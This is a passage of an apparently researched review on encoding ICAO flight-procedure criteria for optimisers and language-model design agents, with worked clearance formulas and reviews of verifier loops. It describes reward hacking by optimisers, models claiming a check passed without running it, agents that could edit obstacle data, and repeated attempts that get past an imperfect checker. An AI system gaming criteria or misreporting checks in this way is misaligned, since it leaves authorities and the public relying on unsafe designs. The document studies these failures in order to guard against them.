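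Huang and colleagues' translation also treats a departure as straight if its turns are less than 120°, which is a questionable reading of the criteria because ICAO's limit for the initial track is 15°. Programmers can misread a standard too, and the optimiser will then apply the mistake to every design.

Huang and colleagues also improved how the program samples its past attempts during training, and report that it learned 28.6% faster and earned 4% more reward. They don't report a compliance rate. Because the reward combines several objectives, the extra 4% could come from shorter or straighter routes without any gain in safety. They also ran two of the designs in a flight simulator and judged them feasible. This is useful evidence that an aircraft can follow the routes, but it doesn't test them against each criterion.

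### Does every airport need a new model?

Zhu and colleagues justify AutoFPDesigner partly by arguing that earlier methods require specialists to redesign the model for each airport. They cite the two genetic algorithms, the 2023 path planner and *DRL-RNP* as examples. They argue that AutoFPDesigner needs only new navigation data.

The complaint is fair for some parts of a model and wrong for others:

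| Part of the model | At a new airport | Under an amended standard |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain, obstacles and runway | New data | No change |
| Corridor widths, clearances and gradient limits | No change | New numbers |
| Construction of turns and obstacle surfaces | No change | New code |
| Number of waypoints and types of leg | A new choice, if fixed in advance | A change if the permitted legs change |
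| Weights and search settings | Often new tuning | Possibly new tuning |

The criteria transfer easily between airports. A 300 m clearance is the same at every airport that uses the standard, and the program can apply it to a new list of obstacles. The difficulties researchers report come from the other choices, such as the route structure, settings and weights. Hasegawa and colleagues would need a new route structure for an airport with a different published procedure, and Toratani and Mori had to readjust their settings. Huang and colleagues warn that the weights for Luzhou may not suit other procedures. This is a safety problem as well as an inconvenience whenever a required clearance depends on a weight, as in the penalty example.

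Models with hard constraints transfer more easily between airports. Sáez and colleagues have applied their framework to further airports, and the model by Andrić and colleagues takes obstacles as input, though the tests described here use an invented runway. AutoFPDesigner was less portable than the argument suggests, because its compliance with the 15-degree rule fell when Zhu and colleagues moved it from Shuangliu to Jiangbei.

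The need to update objective functions when the standard changes is a stronger argument against them. A programmer could change one number if ICAO raised a clearance from 150 m to 160 m, but would have to write and test new code if ICAO introduced a new way to construct turns. Programmers also have to choose which edition to encode. Sáez and colleagues use the 2016 edition of ICAO's design manual for these approaches, although a newer one came out in 2021, because most of the places they study still apply the older criteria.

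### What the function leaves out

An optimiser gives no weight to a criterion missing from its objective function. Suppose a programmer encodes obstacle clearance but forgets the minimum distance between turns, which Andrić and colleagues include as a constraint. An approach has to pass between two hills, turning 60° left around one and then 60° right around the other.

At a ground speed of 100 m/s and a bank of 18°, the turn radius is about 3.1 km. An aircraft flying a smooth arc finishes the first turn 1.8 km after its waypoint and must start the second turn 1.8 km before the next one. The leg between the two waypoints must therefore be at least 3.6 km long, plus the distance flown while the aircraft rolls from one bank to the other. If a 3 km leg gives a shorter route, the optimiser will choose it. The line on the chart clears both hills, but a real aircraft would still be turning left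 when it should have started turning right. It could then drift out of the protection area and into airspace where nobody has checked for obstacles.

Most design criteria make a route longer, steeper or otherwise less convenient, so leaving one out of the objective function usually allows a design that scores better but violates the standard. A more powerful search is more likely to find that design. Reinforcement learning researchers call this reward hacking.

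Criteria that leave room for judgement are also vulnerable. If the programmer lets the optimiser set the extra clearance over windy mountains, it will set it to zero, since extra clearance never improves a route's score. The climb gradient over the 230 m hill would then be 3.61%, even if an experienced designer would have asked for something closer to 4.41%. The programmer has to fix the extra clearance in advance or ask a specialist to set it for each airport.

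Published methods have larger gaps. Sáez and colleagues note that several noise studies optimised only the route's centreline and overlooked the corridor around it and the minimum obstacle clearance. People in hilly country tend to live in the valleys, so a route that avoids populated areas may well cross higher ground, where clearance matters most.

Leaving out the missed approach has a similar effect. In the test with five obstacles beyond the start of the runway, Andrić and colleagues' model had to add a turn to the missed approach. A model without a missed approach would ignore all five obstacles and return the straight route as ideal.

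Data can be missing too. The vertiport study estimates the height of Seoul's buildings at 4 m per storey and leaves out the elevation of the ground, so a ten-storey building counts as 40 m high whether it stands beside the take-off site or on a hill 50 m above it. A direction towards rising ground could therefore score too well even if the formula for obstacle clearance is correct.

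## Can the standard be written as formal rules that a machine checks?

An optimiser that uses penalty terms can accept less obstacle clearance in exchange for a shorter route. A formal rule gives only a pass or a fail, so a shorter route cannot make up for too little clearance. The United States already applies most of its design criteria on a pass-or-fail basis.

### Criteria that already run as software

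The FAA's older design software didn't match its latest rules, and designers often had to calculate by hand. TARGETS replaced most of that work. MITRE's figure of 95% of procedures dates from September 2019, and no newer figure appears to be public. The FAA owns TARGETS and now calls it the "enterprise solution" for about 20,000 procedures. It gives free licences to US airlines, other government agencies and approved companies that design procedures.

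The 95% is a share of procedures, so it doesn't measure how much of the rulebook the software covers. The other 5% came to nearly 1,000 procedures, and MITRE doesn't explain why these fell outside the 95%. They might all have needed the same few missing rules, or hundreds of different ones.

ICAO's criteria have also been implemented in software. IDS AirNav advertises that its commercial design tool has construction rules based on Doc 8168, TERPS and the Canadian standard, though this is the vendor's own claim.

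Once a rule is in code, an authority can rerun it with little effort. MITRE and the FAA have been working on software that identifies the procedures affected by a new obstacle or a changed rule. Before construction starts on a skyscraper, the software could list every procedure the building would make non-compliant. A language model could do the same job using a text encoding of the rule, but it might make a mistake on any procedure it checked.

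Software also has to change when the standard does. FAA's *Memorandum of Agreement* commits the agency's flight standards and aeronautical information offices to releasing new criteria at the same time as the software that applies them. A joint team reviews every draft to make sure that programmers can implement it and to study its likely effects on airspace, charts and existing systems. The central calculation program has to match "the intent of the criteria" and be ready the day they are released.

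With this arrangement, the standard's drafters should find any clause that can't be programmed while they can still rewrite it. But because the same calculation program is used for new designs, periodic reviews and impact studies, a wrong formula in it could let a bad design pass both initially and at every later review.

### Writing the software before the text

*Systems and methods for criteria analysis prototyping* (Barnes, Eckstein and colleagues, 2018), a MITRE-owned patent, describes a method that reverses the usual order. A developer first builds a new criterion in software, and the program then generates the written specification.

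The author starts by drawing a sample procedure on screen from points, lines, arcs and spirals. Each new element depends on earlier ones. The edge of a protection area, for example, might start at a waypoint and run along a line that touches two arcs. The program records these dependencies in a tree, so when the author drags a waypoint, the program recalculates everything that depends on it. The author can also add conditions, so that the program draws one line for a left turn and another for a right turn. When the construction works for every layout the author has tried, the program converts the tree into step-by-step instructions with diagrams.

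Barnes and colleagues give an example of a gap found this way. The standard's author drags a waypoint to make a turn shallower. The line touching the two arcs now crosses the side of the protection area, and an arc that the next step needs can't be drawn. The program highlights the failed step and disables the steps that depend on it. The author can then add a construction for shallow turns or forbid designers to use them. If the standard had been written only in prose, the gap might have gone unnoticed until a designer ran into it years later.

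A patent is weak evidence of how well a method works in use. But the reasoning is sound, and it suggests that a standard is easiest to formalize while people are still writing it.

### The obstacle rule as a formula

The clearance rule for a straight departure fits on one line. Let d be an obstacle's distance from the runway end in metres, h its height above the runway end, and g the climb gradient of the design. The design passes if, for every obstacle in the protection area,

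5 + g × d ≥ h + 0.008 × d

The left side is the aircraft's height when it reaches the obstacle, and the right side is the height that ICAO requires. For the 230 m hill at 8 km:

| Climb gradient | Aircraft's height | Required height | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 269 m | 294 m | Fail |
| 3.6% | 293 m | 294 m | Fail |
| 3.7% | 301 m | 294 m | Pass |

The program also needs a test for whether an obstacle is in the protection area. If the obstacle is x metres beyond the runway end and y metres to one side of the centreline, it is inside when

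y ≤ 150 + x × tan 15°

In code, each exception in the standard becomes a condition. After a turn of more than 15°, the program uses the larger of 0.008 × d and 75 m instead of 0.008 × d alone, and the 3.7% climb then fails. A retrieval system could miss this exception, but the program applies it whenever the route contains such a turn, provided somebody wrote it in.

### What a pass or a proof establishes

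Passing a check shows that one design's numbers satisfy the formula, given the obstacle data supplied, whereas a proof can cover every possible case.

For example, ICAO lets a designer keep the standard 3.3% gradient if no obstacle rises above the 2.5% surface. Does this shortcut always agree with the formula? If an obstacle is no higher than the surface, then

h ≤ 5 + 0.025 × d

Adding 0.008 × d to both sides gives

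h + 0.008 × d ≤ 5 + 0.033 × d

This is the pass condition with a gradient of 3.3%, so the shortcut is consistent with the formula for every height and distance. Testing any number of individual hills could not establish this.

Suppose a programmer mistypes 0.008 as 0.0008. The proof still works, because a smaller clearance is easier to achieve. But the program would require a height of only 236 m over the 230 m hill, so it would pass the standard climb, which is non-compliant because it reaches only 269 m where ICAO requires 294 m.

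A proof can show that a design satisfies the encoded rule, but someone must still establish that the encoded rule means the same as the published one. Researchers call this the faithfulness problem. A solver cannot settle it alone because the published rule is in English.

Typing errors are probably easier to catch than differences in how programmers read the standard. In the earlier example, a hill lies 8 km along the track and 2 km to one side. One programmer measures d along the track, and another measures it directly from the runway end, which gives 8,246 m. With a 3.6% climb, the first program compares 293 m with a requirement of 294 m and fails the design. The second compares 302 m with 296 m and passes it. Neither program has a bug in the ordinary sense, and each would pass any test that its own author was likely to write.

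### Road rules in temporal logic

Road traffic law is a useful comparison because researchers have spent years translating it into formal logic. Many road rules are about events over time, so they often use temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "until" and "within five seconds" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". For example, a rule about red lights becomes a statement that the car stays behind the line until the light is green.

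*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on translating traffic rules into formal logic. Maierhofer and colleagues formalised German motorway rules in a temporal logic that can express time limits. Rizaldi and colleagues, and later Linker and colleagues, encoded parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Experts had to translate these rules by hand.

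One German rule shows what the experts had to add. It requires a driver to keep a distance "large enough that one can stop safely" even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which presents a decision-making system for automated cars, uses this formula, rearranged here:

safe distance = v² / (2a) − u² / (2b) + v × t

Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, a and b are their respective maximum braking rates, and t is the reaction time. If both travel at 30 m/s and the reaction time is one second, the safe distance is 30 m when both can brake at 8 m/s². It rises to 49 m if the car behind can brake at only 6 m/s².

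The legal sentence contains none of those braking or reaction figures. It also says that the distance must "generally" be large enough, and the formula has nothing that corresponds to "generally". Anyone who uses the formula therefore decides several questions that the legislature left open.

Doc 8168 is easier to formalize in this respect because ICAO specifies the bank angle, wind and pilot reaction time for a departure turn. A programmer can therefore copy most of the numbers instead of choosing them.

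*SanDRA* also considers putting the traffic rules in the language model's prompt. It puts them in a separate verification step instead, arguing that prompts invite ambiguous interpretations and leave the reasoning implicit.

### Language models as translators

Translation by hand is slow and has to be repeated after amendments. A language model could instead translate each clause once, and ordinary software would apply the result to every design.

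Using a model to translate the standard into code differs from using it as a design agent, as AutoFPDesigner does. A design agent interprets the rules afresh for each route, so its errors can appear in one design and not in the next. A translator's errors stay in code that people can inspect and test, but an error nobody catches affects every design that depends on the mistranslated clause.

In 2024, GPT-4 accurately translated about 73% of a set of traffic rules into temporal logic, according to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).

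Zin and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-4.1 on 20 rules that German courts have derived from one road marking, the solid white line. GPT-4.1 translated each rule into Prolog, a language in which programs consist of logical rules. People judged whether each translation ran, kept the rule's meaning and left nothing out.

The model got 15 of the 20 rules right with the best method, which prompted it to identify who may do what and under which conditions, describe the scene in words, and then write the rule. For the solid white line, the description states facts that the rule leaves implicit, such as that the road has a lane in each direction. With worked examples instead of these steps, the model got 12 right. When the rules were first rewritten in simplified, more logical English, it got only 11.

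All three methods failed on three rules. One of these forbids drivers to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to overtake without crossing the line, and the translations didn't connect the narrow lane with the prohibition. The best method also failed on the only rule with a measured limit, which forbids stopping within 3 m of the line or where the car would obstruct traffic. A single rule is weak evidence, but Doc 8168 consists largely of measured limits combined with other conditions.

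### Code that runs and is wrong

Software can easily check that a translation is valid code. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), GPT-5's translations of logic problems compiled 98% to 99% of the time with most prompts. But on the harder of the two problem sets, the final answers were right only 70% to 72% of the time, and even a right answer doesn't guarantee that the translation is faithful.

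*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes errors of this kind. A model from January 2024 translated several short rules into code. In one attempt it called a function that didn't exist, which was harmless because the code wouldn't run. Three other translations ran and looked plausible but were wrong. One of these contained a test that was true regardless of the facts.

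Another translation ignored altitude. It used the programming language's distance function, which returns zero metres for a point on the ground and a point 400 km directly above it. In flight procedure design, a similar choice could make a program treat an aircraft as touching every mast it flies over. That error would be obvious, but one that made the required clearance slightly too small would be much harder to notice. According to the paper, newer models translate better, but the only way to find such errors is to run cases whose correct answers somebody already knows.

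### Checking a translation without an answer key

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, look for translation errors by comparing two logical versions of the same rule. A model translates the English rule into logic, translates the logic back into English without seeing the original, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver, a program that decides questions of logic, tests whether the two logical versions always agree. If they don't, at least one of the translations has changed the meaning.

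Amrollahi and colleagues tried this on 227 rules from the Texas traffic and wildlife codes, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Without repair, the two versions agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the code. When a model identified the step that failed and redid it, up to three times, agreement rose to 79% to 95%.

The two logical versions can agree and still both be wrong. Suppose that the first translation drops the 75 m minimum after a turn. The English version made from it won't mention the minimum, so the second logical version won't contain it either.

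To look for such cases, Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate program, a small general-purpose model, to compare the original English with the reconstructed English. It flagged a serious change of meaning in about 16% of the rules that had passed the solver's test. The model isn't very reliable on legal text, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Rules that failed the test had roughly 1.4 to 2.5 times as many flagged changes, which suggests the test is a useful filter. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that even rules that pass shouldn't be used in safety-critical applications unless a qualified expert in formal methods has independently reviewed them.

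A second model can also act as the reviewer. In Kim, Kwack and colleagues' *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), a model converts each legal provision into code with three parts: whether the provision applies, whether the case complies, and how the provision affects other provisions. ICAO's minimum clearance after a turn would fit this structure well. It applies if the turn exceeds 15°, the design complies if the clearance is at least 75 m, and the minimum overrides the 0.8% rule where that rule would give less clearance.

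Another model scores the code on five criteria, including whether the logic is complete, and the first model revises it for up to ten rounds. On European and Korean laws about privacy and AI, the system's F1 scores were 3.1 to 12.3 points higher than those of competing methods. In one Korean case, an agency passed on personal images in June 2020 and disclosed this only in October 2021. A language model working directly from the text classified the agency as compliant because it had disclosed the arrangement. The code, which included a condition on timing, detected the violation.

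This is good evidence that explicit conditions help, but weaker evidence that the code matches the law, because two language models may well make the same error in interpreting a clause.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Experts fill in many facts that a legal or technical text omits, but a version written in formal logic must state them all. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested this with confidentiality agreements. Five models translated contract clauses into logic, and a solver decided whether a given statement followed from them. The results were correct 42% to 75% of the time, compared with 48% for always giving the most common answer.

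One clause limits the use of information to the purpose for which a party disclosed it. A lawyer would probably conclude that nobody may use the information for a purpose not stated in the agreement. Logically, that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the clause doesn't establish. Even trained annotators agreed on only 81% of such questions.

The obstacle formula depends on similar assumptions. The heights of the hill and the aircraft must be measured from the same reference level, and the distance must follow the convention in ICAO's drawing. Translating the formula into formal rules requires writing down these assumptions, which designers apply without thinking.

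Wang and colleagues also asked the models to work through the logic and report the result that the solver would give. All five scored higher this way than the solver did, partly because they filled in assumptions that weren't in the logic. The best reached 83%. But the models sometimes reported conclusions that contradicted the solver's output, without carrying out the formal reasoning they described. If a design agent writes that a route "passed the clearance check", a reviewer should therefore look for the checking program's own output.

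### Comparing independent translations

Comparing two independent encodings can reveal mistakes even when there is no trusted encoding to check them against. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models translate ten provisions of EU law into decision trees. They matched the concepts in each pair of trees, and a solver listed the combinations of facts for which the two trees gave different answers. A language model turned selected combinations into short stories for a legal expert to judge.

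Among the 304 pairs of encodings with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. Pairs that shared most of their structure disagreed about as often as pairs that shared less, so a reviewer can't assume that two encodings agree because they look alike. Vernie and Grabmair deliberately chose complicated provisions, and encodings of simple geometric rules would presumably disagree less often.

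Some disagreements were plain errors. A European directive on unfair contracts gives two grounds for treating a term as not individually negotiated, and either is enough, but one model required both. Other disagreements reflected uncertainty about the law. Eight models split evenly over whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that sorts people by race for the police. The answer depends on an exception in the act, and published commentary is also divided over that exception.

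The method would suit flight procedures. Given the two programs that measure distance differently, a solver could find a case where they disagree, such as the hill 8 km along the track and 2 km to one side, with a 3.6% climb. A designer could settle the disagreement by checking ICAO's drawing, without reading either program.

However, the comparison misses any mistake that both encodings contain. Vernie and Grabmair found an example in the same directive, where two models both turned a rule about one typical case into a complete definition. Teams that use different models, or a model and a human expert, would probably share fewer mistakes, but they would still work from the same text.

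### Which rules resist

Nobody appears to have published what share of Doc 8168 cannot be written as formal rules. The nearest figures come from road and wildlife law. Zin and colleagues found that none of their methods worked on three of 20 rules (15%). In the work by Amrollahi and colleagues, for 26 of 227 rules (11%), at least one model failed with every repair method. Both figures measure what particular models failed to translate, and an expert with enough time would surely encode some of those rules.

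The causes are more useful than the percentages. Amrollahi and colleagues found four:

- The rule used a concept missing from the vocabulary that they had prepared for the models.
- It combined several conditions with "and" and "or".
- It contained an exception, which sometimes came back from the English version with its meaning reversed.
- It set a numerical limit that depended on something else, and the translation dropped the dependency.

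ICAO's 75 m minimum is an example of the last kind because it depends on the size of a turn. These errors occur in translating a rule into formal terms, and a programmer who understands the rule can write it correctly.

Vague terms such as "safe distance" are a different problem. Zin and colleagues' model tended to create a condition called "safe distance" without giving it a number. The code keeps the meaning of the law, but it can't determine whether the rule is met until somebody decides what distance is safe.

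ICAO's extra clearance for windy mountains is partly of this kind. A programmer can encode the permitted range by multiplying the clearance by a factor k:

5 + g × d ≥ h + k × 0.008 × d, with k between 1 and 2

With k = 1.5, the hill requires a climb of 4.01%. The program can detect mountainous terrain from ICAO's numerical definition and stop until the designer enters k and a reason for it. This lets a reviewer see the designer's judgement, but the program does not make that judgement. It accepts any value in the range, so an agent that always entered 1 would always pass.

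Rules about the order of work are also awkward to formalize. ICAO wants the designer to try another route before raising the climb gradient. To check this from the finished design alone, a program would have to show that no acceptable alternative exists, and failing to find one doesn't prove that. A more practical rule would require a record of the rejected routes whenever the gradient exceeds 3.3%. The program could confirm that each rejected route fails, and a reviewer could decide whether the designer had tried enough alternatives.

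Conflicts between rules need an explicit order of priority. Zin and colleagues found that their translations handled many clauses beginning with "unless" but didn't consistently establish which of two conflicting rules should apply. For departures, a programmer would have to state that the exception for low obstacles near the runway overrides the general duty to publish a steeper gradient.

### The three encodings compared

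| | Text encoding | Objective-function encoding | Formal encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any clause, including advice, if it reaches the model | Criteria that a programmer has turned into numbers | Criteria with definite conditions; enough to support 95% of US procedures in 2019 |
| Handling of judgement | The model chooses, and its reasons may be hard to verify | The programmer fixes a value or weight in advance | The program enforces a permitted range and can demand a reason |
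| Repeatability | Varies between runs, prompts and models | The same design gets the same score, but a random search may find different designs | The same design and data always get the same verdict |
| Visibility of failure | Poor, because a fluent answer can hide a broken rule | Clear with a hard constraint; a small penalty can disappear into the total | Clear for encoded rules; none for a rule that is missing or misread |
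| Cost of amendment | New wording, followed by new tests of the model | New numbers or code, and sometimes new weights | New code and tests, and new proofs if there are any |
| What it guarantees | Nothing, though it makes compliance more likely | A good score among the designs tried; compliance only where constraints are hard | The design meets the encoded rules on the data supplied |

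## Does it help if the model proposes and a separate checker decides?

Once the criteria are written as code, a design agent doesn't have to follow them perfectly, because a software checker can test each design and reject any that break a rule. AutoFPDesigner had no checker, and nobody appears to have published one for an agent that designs flight procedures. Researchers have built checkers for agents that design structures, program factory controllers and plan flights, and more of the agents' outputs followed the rules when a checker was used. How far anyone can trust the accepted designs depends on whether the checker's decision is binding and whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent.

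### How the loop works

In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) use language-model agents to choose the dimensions and material of a beam, truss or frame. One program calculates how the structure bends under load, and another compares the result with limits from Chinese building codes. If the design breaks a limit, the agent's next prompt includes the type and size of the violation and the direction in which to change the design. For example, the agent might read that a beam sags 21% more than the code permits and needs a deeper section or a stronger material.

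For the 230 m hill, a similar loop would run as follows:

1. The agent proposes a straight departure with the standard 3.3% climb.
2. The checker calculates that the aircraft would pass the hill at 269 m, where the criteria require 294 m.
3. The software reports the 25 m shortfall to the agent and reminds it to try another route before raising the gradient.
4. The agent moves the route, and the checker tests the whole design again, because the new track may pass over different obstacles.
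5. The loop ends when the design passes every test or the agent runs out of attempts. If it runs out, the system refuses to deliver a design.

Luo and colleagues allow ten rounds. If the design still breaks a limit, the system marks it as failed, lists the remaining violations and leaves the decision to an engineer.

### Blocking an action, or taking the design away from the model

Software can also block a forbidden action when the agent attempts it. In AutoFPDesigner, the tool that calculates coordinates could return an error for any first waypoint outside the 15-degree limit. Giving the agent read-only access to the obstacle survey would stop it from lowering the hill's recorded height to 200 m. But blocking single actions can't enforce rules about the whole route. A series of individually permissible waypoints might still lead the aircraft into a valley with no compliant way out, so the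 finished design needs a check too.

A more drastic option is to use the model only to turn a request into input for a conventional planner. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) did this for travel planning by pairing a language model with a solver that searches for a plan satisfying every constraint. Models that planned trips directly struggled to account for all the constraints.

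*Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach for drones. A pilot might ask the system to check all the forests within 5 km of Purdue University. The language model extracts the starting point, the target and the radius. Ordinary algorithms then choose the stops and draw the path, so the model can't misplace a waypoint.

Even with a separate checker, the model can misunderstand the request. It extracts only the kinds of information named in its prompt, so a remark such as "this is an urgent medicine delivery" doesn't affect the route. In flight procedure design, a model that confused runway 02L with 02R could produce a compliant departure from the wrong runway, and no test against Doc 8168 would detect the mistake. So someone has to confirm the input. Yuan and colleagues let the pilot approve the plan at each stage, and Luo and colleagues show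 the user a drawing of the structure before analysing it.

A conventional planner doesn't necessarily enforce every constraint, either. If the drone system's route planner finds no route that meets the constraints, it returns a direct line from start to finish. For one demonstration, Yuan and colleagues set the path planner to favour a short path over avoiding bad weather and restricted airspace. They also allow up to 876 km between fuel stops, the range of a full 80-litre tank, although they estimate that a take-off and landing together use about 10 litres. The planner would apply this limit consistently, but the drone would run out of fuel on the longest permitted legs. The evidence for the system is three demonstrations, which can't show how often problems like these would arise.

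### Results with and without a checker

Three other projects report success rates that can be compared with those for structural design. Shim and Wei had GPT-4 Turbo plan tours that visit every city on a list (*Constraint-aware path planning from natural language instructions using large language models*, 2026). Tabrizian, Aziz and colleagues present FRAMe, which plans routes for electric air taxis around no-fly zones near Dallas (*End-to-End LLM Flight Planning with RAG-based Memory and Multi-modal Coach Agent*, 2026). Chen, Hu and colleagues generated programs for industrial controllers, the small computers that run factory equipment (*Compilation Is Not Correctness*, 2026).

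| System and task | Without checker | With checker | What does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, structures | 56.8% | 98.6% | Structural analysis and code limits |
| Shim and Wei, city tours | 85.6% | 95.4% | Largely the language model itself |
| Tabrizian and colleagues, air taxi routes (DeepSeek-R1) | 87.1% | 93.8% | Geometric tests, plus a model that judges preferences |
| Chen and colleagues, controller programs | 74.6% | 83.3% | A compiler and tests written by a model |

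The tasks differ too much to rank the systems by their percentages. The structural experiment gives the best evidence that the checker caused the improvement. Without the checker's feedback, a single prompt, one agent with tools and a team of five agents all reached 56.8%, so adding agents alone made no difference. Replacing DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no detectable difference either, though this comparison covered only five cases. The feedback loop took two to three times as much computation.

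However, Luo and colleagues used the same checker to repair the designs and to score them. The 98.6% is therefore the share of designs that satisfied the checker, which could include designs that break rules the checker lacks. They compared the structural calculations with textbook solutions and a separate commercial program, and the results agreed to within 3%. This is good evidence that the physics is right, but it doesn't test whether the checker contains the right limits from the codes. They leave a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work.

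The loop also lowered the structures' average minimum safety factor from about 10.4 to 6.7 by trimming surplus material. This is reasonable engineering, but a design near the limit depends more on the checker being accurate. If the checker overestimated the height of a flight departure by 5 m, a departure with a true margin of 50 m would still comply, but one that only appeared to have a 2 m margin would not.

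### A verdict has to be binding

A success rate below 100% can mean that the system delivered bad designs or that it refused to deliver any. In the structural experiment, about six of 440 runs ended with a non-compliant design, and the system flagged all of them. Shim and Wei found that most models struggled to produce valid tours of more than 15 to 20 cities. Their verification step detected the violations and warned the user even when the model couldn't repair them.

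FRAMe's checker identifies invalid plans but doesn't stop them. It uses geometric tests to determine whether the route stays inside the permitted area, connects the right endpoints and avoids every no-fly zone. Tabrizian and colleagues describe it as a gate, but their published algorithm stores the result in a database and returns the plan either way. The 6.2% of DeepSeek-R1's plans that were invalid had therefore failed tests that the system can run. When GPT-5.4 was the planner, 44.4% of plans were invalid even with the checker.

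If the software had withheld these plans, every plan it delivered would have passed its own tests, and the operator would have received no plan for the remaining requests. That is clearly better for a published flight procedure. But the tests leave out other traffic, battery limits and the way the aircraft moves, so a plan that passes might still be unsafe to fly.

Tabrizian and colleagues also ran A\*, a conventional path-finding algorithm, which produced valid routes every time. Its routes cleared the no-fly zones by an average of 1.9 km, compared with 3.9 to 5.0 km for the language models working alone. They take the models' wider clearance as evidence that language models are better at following an operator's preferences. But a programmer could enlarge the zones before running A\*, so the comparison understates what the conventional method can do, at least for preferences that are easy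 to express as numbers.

### How many bad designs get through?

The remaining risk is the share of accepted designs that break a rule. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 designs and 10% of them break a rule. A checker that misses 1% of the violations rejects 99 of the 100 bad designs and passes one. If it also passes all 900 good designs, the authority receives 901 designs, one of which is bad, so the remaining risk is 1/901, or about 0.11%.

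In general,

bad share = b × m / (b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − r))

Here b is the share of proposals that break a rule, m is the share of those the checker misses, and r is the share of good designs it rejects. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for systems that generate several answers and choose among those a checker accepts.

The calculation is sensitive to m, which must be the checker's miss rate on this agent's violations. Suppose the agent and the checker both measure the distance to the hill, which is 2 km off the track, in a straight line from the runway end instead of along the track. The agent then proposes a 3.6% climb when the criteria require 3.61%. The checker passes it, and will miss every violation of this kind.

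The table shows what happens when some of the agent's violations come from a misreading that the checker shares. The checker still misses 1% of the other violations, except in the row where its miss rate is half that.

| Situation | Bad designs per 10,000 | Bad designs missed | Bad share of accepted designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1,000 | 10 | 0.11% |
| Agent breaks rules half as often | 500 | 5 | 0.05% |
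| Checker misses half as many | 1,000 | 5 | 0.06% |
| A tenth of violations come from a shared misreading | 1,000 | 109 | 1.2% |
| Half of violations come from a shared misreading | 1,000 | 505 | 5.3% |

Halving the error rate of either the agent or the checker roughly halves the risk. If half the violations come from a misreading that the agent and checker share, the risk is nearly 50 times as high as it would be if their errors were independent, so independence matters more than a modest improvement in either rate.

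An ordinary test of the checker might not reveal the problem. A tester could insert 1,000 known errors into compliant designs and find that the checker catches 990, a miss rate of about 1% for the errors the tester thought of. If the tester also measures distance the wrong way, none of the 1,000 will test for that mistake.

### Are two models independent?

A second language model is easy to add as a checker because it needs no programming, but the available evidence suggests that models make many of the same mistakes. Iyengar analysed about 11,000 wrong answers to maths problems, each judged by eight language models. On average, a judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. At least six of the eight judges accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases, compared with about 15% expected if their errors had been independent. Using a majority vote of nine judgements instead of a single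 judgement slightly increased the acceptance of wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%. Voting did help on a set of science questions, so its effect depends on the task.

A checker from a different company may still share the agent's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), however, finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. The average correlation among its ten judges was 0.21. If an agent erred on 10% of designs and a checker on 1%, a correlation of 0.21 would mean that both erred on about 0.7% of designs, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent.

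Even a different type of automatic judge can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper models built to make decisions, and reports that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include overly literal reading and unwritten conventions. ICAO's convention for measuring distance is the same kind of problem.

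Language models also currently miss too much to serve as the final check. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could judge from radio calls and weather reports if a situation was dangerous. Their F1 scores, averaged over the safe and dangerous cases, were typically above 0.85. A score near 0.85 corresponds to roughly one wrong judgement in eight. Only 63 of the 94 test cases were dangerous, so even a model with a perfect score could have a true miss rate of nearly 5%.

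Conventional software that applies the criteria is likely to fail in different ways from a language model. It doesn't lose track of a waypoint or overlook a rule because the prompt is long. But it can be based on a misreading of the standard, and if a language model translated the standard into that software, the design agent may well share the misreading. The errors are more likely to be independent if separate programmers write the software from the original document, including its drawings.

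### What happens when the agent keeps trying

The main objection to these loops is that, with repeated attempts, the model can produce a wrong answer that the checker accepts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes this argument for software tests and model judges. If a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, generating more answers doesn't help anyone distinguish those errors from correct answers.

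The danger is greatest when no compliant design exists. If every proposal for a difficult airport breaks a rule and the checker misses 1% of violations at random, a single attempt has a 1% chance of getting an unsafe design accepted. That chance rises to 9.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

This also means that a pass on a late attempt deserves less trust. Suppose that 5% of requests have no compliant solution. For the other 95%, the agent breaks a rule on 10% of attempts, and the checker again misses 1% of violations. If attempts are independent and the checker never rejects a good design, the risk depends on which attempt first passes:

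| First attempt to pass | Chance that the accepted design breaks a rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 85% |

The agent usually solves a solvable request on the first or second attempt, so after four rejections the request is probably impossible. In practice the increase would be less steep, because feedback lets an agent repair a design instead of starting again. In the structural experiment, most cases needed only a few rounds.

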